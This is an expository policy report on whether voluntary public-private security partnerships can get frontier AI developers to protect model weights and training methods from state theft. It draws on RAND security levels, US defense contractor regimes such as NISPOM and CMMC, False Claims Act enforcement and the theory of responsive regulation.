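# Voluntary Public-Private Security Partnerships as an Alternative to Mandated Regimes

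## What voluntary security partnerships are and what they are meant to protect

In a voluntary public-private security partnership, a government tries to improve the security of private firms without compelling them. A firm can refuse to join, or leave later, without legal penalty. Governments run these partnerships with the owners of power grids, ports, banks and chemical plants, and usually offer members benefits such as advice, money, intelligence about attackers or protection from lawsuits. The alternative is a mandated regime, in which a law, regulation or contract imposes security duties and the government enforces them with inspections and penalties, as the United States does with its defense contractors.

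Governments now face the same choice with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These private firms hold assets that foreign states have reason to want. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked public-private partnerships sixth among the most important things to work on in AI security. The paper's reasoning is that no company can handle state attackers alone. Three of its writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the firm could profit from the recommendations.

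### What a state would steal or sabotage

The main target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, explains that weights attract thieves because using them takes far fewer resources than producing them. Training requires a company's chips, data and know-how, and estimates at the time put its cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and limits on use.

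Thieves can steal a model's weights months before its release. RAND counted five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that run on another organization's machines. The first three can all come before the public hears of a model. A rival state would probably gain most from stealing unreleased models, because it cannot get anything comparable by paying for access.

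Model weights run to terabytes, and few people need to read the complete files, so a company can protect them by keeping them on a small number of guarded servers and watching for large transfers.

Training methods lack this protection, since some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The study lists 44 ways of obtaining these insights, compared with the 38 RAND listed for weights. The experts consulted worried most about people, including employees who unintentionally reveal information in casual conversation.

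Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen method is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a thief who has those can use it to improve one model after another.

Sabotage gets less attention in this literature. A hostile state might damage a developer's data centers, or corrupt its training data so that the finished model misbehaves when triggered. Both RAND studies concentrate on theft, so the security levels described below measure protection against copying, not resistance to sabotage. Some controls, such as screening staff and limiting access, would plausibly help against both theft and sabotage.

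Few thefts are publicly known. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its time had permanently leaked. There may be more. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

Copying a model by querying it is better documented. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without access to the weights. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of doing this on an industrial scale, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had by then reported 16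 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). These are accusations by one government, and they concern companies sending queries, not a spy service operating inside a developer's network.

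### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly rate how well a developer protects its model weights on a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

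| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover |
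| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with techniques years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can run operations the size of an SL4 attack more than 100 times a year.

The demands on a company rise unevenly across the security levels. Up to SL2, it does roughly what any careful technology firm does, using multifactor login, encryption, prompt software updates and outside testers. SL3 adds a program against insider threats and borrows from the US Defense Department's standards for its contractors. At SL4, the company gives up some speed and convenience to ban unauthorized devices, put special hardware between the weights and everything else, and maintain four independent layers of defense, up from two at SL3. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in production use, keeping weights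 on a network with no outside connection. Protecting training methods at that level is even more intrusive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures that include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5, the top security level, "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which proposes a standard for that level, cites the government's specifications for secure intelligence facilities and shielded rooms.

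The security levels rest on expert judgment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the largest state operations. RAND describes the levels as a rough tool for calibration, not a compliance regime.

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain where they stand on the scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company then met SL3. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, offers a guess that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, but notes that no one states this publicly. If the guess is about right, the developers are near the point where moving up a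 level becomes burdensome.

### Who bears the cost and who bears the harm

By default, a developer pays for its own security, including the cost of slower research. If a state steals the weights, the developer loses part of its lead and perhaps some customers. Much of the remaining harm falls on others, such as a hospital attacked with the stolen model or a government whose adversary now has it. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would like. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in measures that companies "cannot justify commercially." The size of the gap depends on what the model can do, and it is hard to estimate for general improvements in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether the spread of such improvements does society more good than harm.

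### From information sharing to statute

Governments can try to close that gap in several ways, some of which bind the firm much more than others. Information sharing binds it least. In the September 2026 advisory on distillation, for example, the agencies told developers what they had seen but did not require them to act. Advice goes a little further because it concerns a particular firm. CISA, for instance, sends security advisers to privately owned sites to look for weak points and suggest repairs, but the owner can ignore their suggestions.

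Governments can offer firms grants or legal protection. The US Port Security Grant Program has paid part of the cost of security projects at ports, including private terminals, and firms that take the money accept conditions on how they spend it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 promised companies protection from lawsuits over the cyber-threat data they shared, provided they followed its rules for sharing.

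Testing agreements give the government access to at least one of a developer's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers, as does the UK AI Security Institute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a confidential framework for models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

Joint frameworks cover how a whole company manages security. The best known is the Cybersecurity Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with industry. Such frameworks are closer to the mandatory end of the range because customers and regulators can later require them, as a 2017 executive order did with NIST's for US federal agencies. NIST's framework remains voluntary for private firms, and each decides how much security it needs. RAND saw a problem in that flexibility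 because companies can reach very different conclusions about what robust security takes. That is tolerable when a company mainly answers for its own finances, but much less so when its failures would hurt the wider public.

Defense contracts fall on the border between voluntary and mandated arrangements. A company can refuse a contract, but once it signs, the security terms are binding, and the Defense Department can require proof of compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Statutory rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, are mandatory for any company that wants to do business where they apply. The code of practice that accompanies the Act covers information security for developers of the most advanced models.

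A legal mandate does not necessarily require strong security. California's SB 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, but a company could do both while its model weights remained badly protected. A voluntary program could in principle set much higher security standards.

### Four questions for every case

The label "voluntary" covers many kinds of arrangements, and four questions help to compare them: who pays, what the firm gets, who checks compliance, and what happens if the firm quits or falls short. A private company that voluntarily adopts the NIST framework, for example, pays the full cost of adoption and gets free guidance and a common vocabulary. The government does not check its compliance, and the company owes no penalty if it drops the framework.

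Most leading AI developers have published their own safety frameworks, which usually include security measures. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow these frameworks are still limited and that no standard external audit exists.

The larger question is whether voluntary arrangements can get firms to adopt burdensome security measures, or only those they would adopt anyway. The number of firms that join a program and how much of it they carry out do not settle this. Every developer might join a partnership and reach SL2 without the partnership having changed anything, since a company with customers and trade secrets has its own reasons to go that far. SL4 is a better test because it is the first level designed to stop the routine operations of state agencies, and because it is where protection begins to slow a company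 down while it is racing its competitors. Evidence that partnership works would be a firm that accepted such a slowdown because of the partnership and kept the protections in place as the burden grew.

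## Defense contractors: security by contract, inspection and certification

The United States has required defense contractors to protect its secrets for decades, and any voluntary partnership has to be judged against the results. The Defense Department runs two security regimes for its suppliers. One covers classified information, and its basic structure has changed little for a generation. The other covers sensitive but unclassified information, and the department and its suppliers still disagree over how to check compliance. In July 2026 the department suspended the second regime's most demanding part.

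### Clearing a company for classified work

A company that handles classified information must follow the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The manual is a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. It took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to implement it, according to *NISPOM in 2026* (Jones, 2026).

The company first needs a facility clearance, a government finding that the firm as a whole can hold classified information. It cannot apply for one itself, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees roughly 10,000 cleared companies, then reviews the firm's legal status, business record and owners. The firm must name a senior manager who answers for security, a security officer who runs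 the program and an official responsible for insider threats. All of them need personal clearances at the same level as the company's.

Other employees also need clearances if they will see classified material, but the company may request them only for the smallest number who need access. With rare exceptions, they must be US citizens. Each fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as debts, criminal record and foreign relatives. The government then investigates at its own expense and decides whether to grant the clearance. Cleared employees must keep reporting foreign travel and foreign contacts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*.

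DCSA reviews foreign ownership separately. The company completes Standard Form 328, a certificate that the eCFR's *Information collections* links to the rules on reporting and foreign control. The form covers, among other things, whether foreigners own 5 percent or more of any class of the company's shares and how much of its income comes from abroad. If DCSA sees a risk, the remedy depends on how much control the foreign owner has. For a minor shareholder, a board resolution excluding that shareholder from classified matters may be enough. A majority owner may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved. A company that refuses the remedy does not get a clearance.

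Once cleared, the company keeps classified documents in approved safes or rooms. It cannot process classified data on a computer system until DCSA authorizes it. The company trains its staff and inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies the inspection in writing. At the end of a contract, the company must return the government's material, according to DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule*.

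Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements* (2026), the company must also report suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI. It must tell DCSA about lost documents, suspicious approaches to staff, damaging information about a cleared employee and changes in ownership. It must promptly tell the Defense Department about intrusions into its classified networks.

DCSA inspectors visit the firm, interview employees and rate it on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. If the firm fails to fix serious problems, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts, or revoke the clearance, which ends all its classified work. Revocation could put a company that depends on such work out of business.

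### Unclassified secrets and the end of the voluntary approach

Much of the engineering detail behind a weapon, including drawings, test results and manufacturing tolerances, is unclassified and stored on the ordinary office networks of thousands of suppliers. A facility clearance does little to protect those networks. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft, including the C-17 transport made by Boeing, which had held clearances for decades.

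The Defense Department began with a partnership in 2007, sharing intelligence about attackers with a small group of large contractors that reported intrusions on their own networks in return. It opened the program to all eligible firms with security clearances in 2012. Members received, at little cost, warnings they could not have bought. But joining did not commit a firm to any standard of protection, and contractors without clearances, including the small suppliers that were often the easiest to break into, could not join until 2024.

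In November 2013 the department added mandatory requirements through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (the DFARS is its supplement to the federal procurement rules). After revisions in 2015 and 2016, the clause required contractors to implement NIST Special Publication 800-171 by the end of 2017. That publication lists 110 security requirements, such as multifactor login, encryption and regular review of system logs. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days. It must also include the clause in any subcontract under which the subcontractor will handle the protected information.

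The clause included no way to check compliance. By signing the contract, a firm in effect attested that it met the requirements, and the department mostly took its word. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined contractors' networks and found that firms were not consistently using multifactor login, enforcing strong passwords or fixing known weaknesses, although their contracts required all three. Contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. From late 2020 the department required contractors to grade themselves against the 110 requirements and file the score, which can range from minus 203 to 110, in a government database. Officials could now review a score, but in most cases it was still the firm's own assessment.

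### Certification and its suspension

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was the department's answer. It added few new security requirements for most firms. What it added was proof, which a firm would have to supply before it could win a contract. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, and Gotthelf (2026), in *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report*, describe three levels:

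| CMMC level | Information the firm handles | What it must have in place | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | Basic safeguards | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | All 110 requirements of NIST 800-171 | The firm itself or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same, plus protections against advanced attackers | The Defense Department |

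The Pentagon expected 93 percent of firms handling controlled unclassified information to need an outside assessment, 5 percent to assess themselves and 2 percent to be assessed by the department itself, according to figures reproduced by the compliance vendor Secureframe.

The department introduced CMMC in 2020, redesigned it and finalized the new version in 2024. It began applying that version on November 10, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *DoD Begins Phased Implementation of CMMC Final Rule*. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due to begin on November 10, 2026, would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts, and Phase 3 was to widen the requirement a year later. The department suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026. A September 3 memo then directed contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense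 Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

Few firms were ready. PreVeil (2026), which sells compliance software, put the number of Level 2 certificates at about 1,600 in June. Smith, reporting on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, writes that about 80,000 contractors need Level 2, so about 2 percent had it. Industry estimates of how many need it run as high as 100,000, which would lower the share to about 1.6 percent.

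A shortage of assessors is the usual explanation. The accreditation body, the Cyber AB, had authorized 92 assessment firms by December 2025. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported 103 in May, and PreVeil reported 105 in June, some of them booked until the end of the year. GAO criticized the department for not documenting what it would do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials pointed to waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose.

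The consultancy ISI disputes this explanation. Its *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that assessors have used less than 10 percent of their capacity on average since the program began. In the latest period it measured, they could have carried out 1,496 assessments and completed about 8 percent of that number. ISI's explanation is that contractors were not ready to be assessed, so assessors spent their time on advice and rehearsals. Both companies sell help with compliance, and both could be right if the best-known assessors are fully booked while others wait for clients. Other industry evidence fits ISI's explanation better. Consultants told Heckmann (2026), in *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms*, that many companies were both unprepared and overconfident. Two vendor surveys covered by Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls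 Behind*, suggest the same. If ISI is right, a large share of the firms that had promised to meet the 110 requirements by 2017 could not have shown in 2026 that they did.

The department gave cost as its reason for the suspension. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens," according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (the administration now calls the department the Department of War). DefenseScoop reported that government research had suggested Phase 2 would push many businesses out of defense work. A task force began a 60-day review and asked industry a set of questions, later published by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). One was whether self-assessments, to which the department was returning, improve security in practice.

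The task force received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies said the program should become more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. At a House hearing on November 18, with the pause still in place, small contractors were still pressing for changes. Meanwhile the department relies on self-assessments and what the DoD CIO, Davies's office, calls select government-led assessments. The contract clause remains in force, as the Cyber AB noted in its reply to the task force. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in their continued role, also argued that reform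 should make compliance cheaper without weakening the requirement.

The pause is also a rough test of what firms do when the government stops insisting on proof. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey by the assessment company Redspin, in which 78.2 percent of contractors had either obtained a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor or were still working toward certification, while 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed down. Three quarters saw value in certification beyond eligibility for contracts. Redspin sells assessments, and firms that answer a survey on the subject are probably more interested in certification than the rest. Firms also remained under pressure, since the requirement may return, the clause still binds, and large contractors can demand certificates from their suppliers whatever the Pentagon does.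 Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors in the survey said they were relaxing the requirement. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what firms would do if they were free to choose, but it does suggest that a powerful customer can keep a standard in use for a while after the government stops enforcing it.

### Who pays

Estimates of the cost per firm vary widely, partly because they count different things. The Pentagon's analysis for the 2024 rule put a Level 2 outside assessment at nearly $105,000 for a small firm and about $118,000 for a larger one over the three-year cycle. It put self-assessment at roughly $37,000 and $49,000, respectively. These figures exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because the department reasoned that the 2013 clause already required contractors to meet them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports Small Business Administration (SBA)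 estimates that a small firm's total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one.

If the SBA's two groups of firms are otherwise alike, the outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the cost. The rest comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which remain in force despite the suspension. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the November hearing that he had been quoted just under $200,000 (close to $40,000 per employee) for preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass.

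Contractors can pass some of their security costs on to the government. Federal procurement rules let a firm charge government contracts for reasonable security spending, including what it must spend to meet military requirements. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's allowable costs plus a fee. Security usually goes into overhead, which the firm spreads over all its business. A company that spends $1 million on security and does 60 percent of its business under such contracts would recover about $600,000. For classified work, the standard security clause also entitles the firm to a price adjustment if the government changes the security requirements after the contract begins.

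Under a fixed-price contract, by contrast, the firm receives the agreed sum whatever it spends, so it recovers security costs only if it was able to include them in its bid. Many small suppliers are fixed-price subcontractors who compete on price, and they must pay for security before they know whether they will win the work. The firms least able to afford compliance therefore tend to have the least chance of passing on the cost.

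Vague government instructions add to the expense. Witnesses at the November hearing said inconsistent marking leads suppliers to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, described the effect on specialists such as heat-treatment shops, which need the full engineering drawing to do their work. The supply chain loses those that cannot meet the requirements.

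### Punishing false attestation

With outside assessment on hold, the False Claims Act is the main deterrent against lying. It makes a firm liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor can be liable for billing the Pentagon while ignoring its contract's security terms, or for filing an inflated score. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives the people who know most about a firm's security a reason to come forward.

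On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two aerospace companies that worked on Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies billed for work while knowing they had not met their security obligations. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the alleged failures included missing security plans, incompletely implemented controls, inaccurate assessments and the use of a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard. The government based its claims on poor security and false accounts of it, without alleging that anyone had broken in.

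This makes a contractor's self-assessment more than a promise. The Act would not normally reach an AI developer that overstates its security in a voluntary pledge, because the developer has not billed the government for anything. But punishment under the Act comes late. In the ILC case, more than eight years passed between the first alleged false claim and the settlement, during which a foreign intelligence service could have copied the drawings. The Act also depends on someone noticing the false claim and reporting it.

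### Losses despite the rules

Full compliance has not stopped serious losses either. Edward Snowden held a clearance and worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a cleared contractor, when he took a vast number of documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. Harold Martin, another Booz Allen employee, was arrested in 2016 after hoarding classified material at home for about two decades, during which he worked for several contractors. Both men were on government premises and using government systems, so the cases reflect on the NSA's security at least as much as on the company's. Still, they show that background checks and reporting duties can miss a determined insider for years. Booz Allen kept its facility clearance and remained a major contractor, which raises doubt about the final penalty, since the government may find it hard to cut off a firm on which it depends.

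There is little public evidence on whether certified firms lose less unclassified information than other firms, because certification is too new and victims rarely publicize intrusions by states. Level 2 was not meant to stop the most capable intelligence services.

### Bringing AI suppliers in

Both regimes protect the government's information. A frontier AI developer with a defense contract could fully protect the Pentagon's data and still leave its own model weights exposed, because the weights are the company's property and normally fall outside the rules. Extending these regimes to AI therefore requires a new legal basis.

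Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI systems it buys, with attention to insider threats, tampering and theft, and to work them into its procurement rules. The provision started in the Senate committee's bill, which Friedman (2025) covered in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*.

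S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would go further into the companies themselves. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2026. It would cover companies that have or are seeking Defense Department contracts totaling at least $100 million for AI systems or services, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA (2026) says this means, in practice, the frontier developers and firms that build on their models.

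The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. Covered companies would then report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent model weights from being stolen or tampered with. They would also report known or suspected incidents such as espionage and sabotage. They would file this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days, and they would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute national security risk. The defense secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

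The bill borrows the 72-hour notice and the repeated certification from the older regimes but has no equivalent of the 110 requirements. As with California's SB 53, a developer could comply and still have weak protection. The sponsors' first aim is visibility into developers' security. In an October letter to the defense secretary and the White House budget director, Banks asked the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the developers have and where the gaps are, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited a former Google engineer's January conviction for economic espionage and argued that companies could not handle the threat alone.

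Other proposals are less strict. In June Representative Ronny Jackson offered an amendment to the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would have the Pentagon write guidance for AI contractors on vetting, access controls and monitoring. Contractors would not have to adopt any of it (House Rules Committee, *Insider Threat Risk Assessment and Voluntary Guidance for Certain Artificial Intelligence Contractors*, 2026). Banks and Senator Adam Schiff filed an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks to the Senate's bill (Congressional Record).

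None of the 2026 proposals had become law by mid-November. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and had not advanced further by October. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July, but a motion to take up the Senate version failed that month and the Senate has not returned to it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise. Bills not enacted by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control the committees.

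Even if S. 5601 passed, it would apply only to companies that want the Pentagon's business. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, and in May 2026 it signed new agreements with eight companies. It left out Anthropic, with which it is in dispute over limits on the military use of Claude. A contractor that builds only missiles has to accept the Pentagon's terms, but a developer that sells mainly to businesses and the public could turn the contracts down. If it kept them and charged security to overhead, as contractors usually do, the government would cover only a small share of the cost, in proportion to its share of the developer's business.

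## Why firms keep or drop voluntary commitments

A developer that can turn down Pentagon contracts needs another reason to accept security measures that slow it down. Scholars of regulation have studied why firms accept such burdens in coal mines, nursing homes, factories and nuclear plants. Much of their work concerns the belief that the government will impose something worse on firms that refuse.

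### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). Braithwaite, a criminologist, had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work. He and Ayres sought to move past an old dispute over whether firms obey only when threatened or respond to gentle persuasion.

Braithwaite's fieldwork partly supported both views. Nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted, and managers said they did so because it was the law or because residents needed it. Other managers, and sometimes the same ones at other times, thought only about money. Firms that think this way will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that punishes first offenses insults well-meaning managers, and its inspectors spend their time in court instead of on site.

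Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended a tit-for-tat strategy. The regulator cooperates at first, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. The political scientist John Scholz had already used game theory to reach the same recommendation, assuming that firms cared only about minimizing their costs. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the strategy was unusually robust because it seemed to work whatever a firm's motive.

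Tit for tat needs punishments of varying severity, which the book arranges in a pyramid. In its main example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's license and finally revokes it. Most cases should end at the bottom of the pyramid. A regulator that can only revoke licenses has little power over ordinary offenses, because firms don't believe it will close a company over a minor one.

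A similar pyramid applies to whole industries. The government begins by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can make each firm write its own rules, which officials approve and enforce. The next level is detailed government rules, and the top level is detailed rules with automatic penalties.

According to Ayres and Braithwaite, tough options at the top of the enforcement pyramid make cooperation at the bottom possible. A government that gives up those options should expect less self-regulation, though not necessarily at once. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the threat to the 5 percent was credible. The percentages are one official's impression, but they suggest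 how a voluntary program might decay. If a few firms stop complying and go unpunished, the majority may gradually conclude that they are paying for something their competitors have dropped.

The threat of regulation can also return after it fades. By 1982, enforcement of the US Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of its 1977 peak. A public backlash followed, and in 1984 enforcement was 30 percent above the 1977 level. A firm that expects such a swing may keep its protections while enforcement is weak because rebuilding them in a hurry would cost more.

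### Co-regulation and the shadow of hierarchy

Under co-regulation, an industry writes or runs the rules while a public authority approves and enforces them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a looser version, in which an industry association regulates its members with some government oversight. One of their examples is a code of conduct for computerized supermarket checkouts in Australia. The retailers' association negotiated it with the government's trade practices commission and consumer groups while one Australian parliament had a bill before it to require a price on every item. Under the code, a customer who finds that the checkout charged the wrong price gets the product free. In another example, British financial associations wrote and enforced most of the rules for their members, but the state could rewrite them.

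If the government loses interest, the two arrangements should hold up differently. The British one rested on legal powers, which remain available until repealed, although officials may use them less. The checkout code gave customers a reason to enforce it, so it could survive official neglect. People who use an AI model cannot enforce its security in the same way, because they cannot see how well the developer guards the weights.

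The shadow of hierarchy is the effect that a credible threat of legislation or punishment has on voluntary conduct. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a 2008 article by Héritier and Sandra Eckert, examines voluntary environmental agreements by the European plastics and paper industries. The threat of legislation made the industries willing to regulate themselves, but it was weak once they had headed off the legislation and were carrying out their promises. The two industries performed differently, which the article attributes to market incentives. This is plausible, since paper mills can use recovered paper as a raw material, while recycled PVC is harder to sell.

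This finding makes the timing of a threat important. A firm has the strongest reason to sign an agreement when a bill is pending, and signing helps defeat the bill. The expensive work comes afterward, when the firm has less to fear from legislation. On this account, governments that drop a threat in return for a promise should expect many firms to join but follow through poorly. The commitments that firms do keep are probably the ones that pay for themselves.

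A credible threat of legislation does not always help, even at the start. Meyer, in a discussion paper for the London School of Economics, studied European companies that move freight by a combination of road, rail and water. The industry was trying to regulate itself when the European Commission suddenly threatened to legislate. Companies found the threat very credible and public bodies had fairly high control over the process, so the theory predicted success, but the threat was counterproductive. This is a single case, but it counts against the idea that credibility is enough.

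### When a measure is worth adopting

These ideas can be combined into a simple condition. A firm adopts a security measure when

cost − subsidy ≤ private loss avoided + inducements + (chance that refusal brings a mandate × cost of that mandate)

The cost includes any slowdown in the firm's work. The private loss avoided is what the firm would otherwise expect to lose from theft or sabotage, excluding harm to others. Inducements are benefits other than the subsidy, such as intelligence or legal protection. The last term expresses the shadow of hierarchy, the threat of a mandate, as a cost to the firm. It should include only the extra risk created by the firm's own refusal, because a mandate that is coming anyway gives the firm no reason to volunteer except to get the work done early.

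In this invented example, a developer is considering a measure that would cost $400 million and save it $150 million in expected losses. Inspections and paperwork would raise the cost to $600 million under a mandate. The only possible inducement is a grant.

| Invented case | Cost after grant | Private loss avoided | Value of avoiding a mandate | Total benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
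| No grant; refusal adds 30 points to the chance of a mandate | 400 | 150 | 180 | 330 | Declines |
| 25% grant; refusal adds 30 points | 300 | 150 | 180 | 330 | Adopts |
| 25% grant; refusal adds 5 points | 300 | 150 | 30 | 180 | Declines |

Without a grant, the firm would accept only if refusing raised the chance of a mandate by at least about 42 percentage points. If refusing raised it by only 5 points, the government would have to pay 55 percent of the cost. A weak threat of a mandate therefore makes a voluntary program much more expensive for taxpayers.

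The third case is the realistic one when a threat is aimed at a whole industry. Legislators usually judge an industry by its overall conduct, so one firm's refusal changes their decision only a little. Suppose six identical developers face a possible mandate, and each refusal adds 5 percentage points to its chance. With the grant, they would all be better off if everyone joined, because each would pay 300 and gain 330. But any one of them would do even better by refusing while the others joined, since it would save 300 and give up only 180. If all six reason this way, nobody joins and each faces a 30 percent chance of the mandate.

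The problem eases when one firm's conduct can decide the outcome. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so a conspicuous refusal by one might move legislators more than a refusal by one of several thousand small defense suppliers. A government can also threaten a firm directly, for example with inspections if it stays out. Ayres and Braithwaite put some hope in industry associations, which can press members not to ruin things for everyone else. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program relied on an association to do this. But an association has to be willing to confront the members who fund it.

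Ayres and Braithwaite discuss work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm may gain by delaying compliance even when complying is worthwhile, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions in negotiation. The temptation to delay is large for a company in a race. The remedy in Ayres and Braithwaite's book is to increase the penalties the longer the firm waits.

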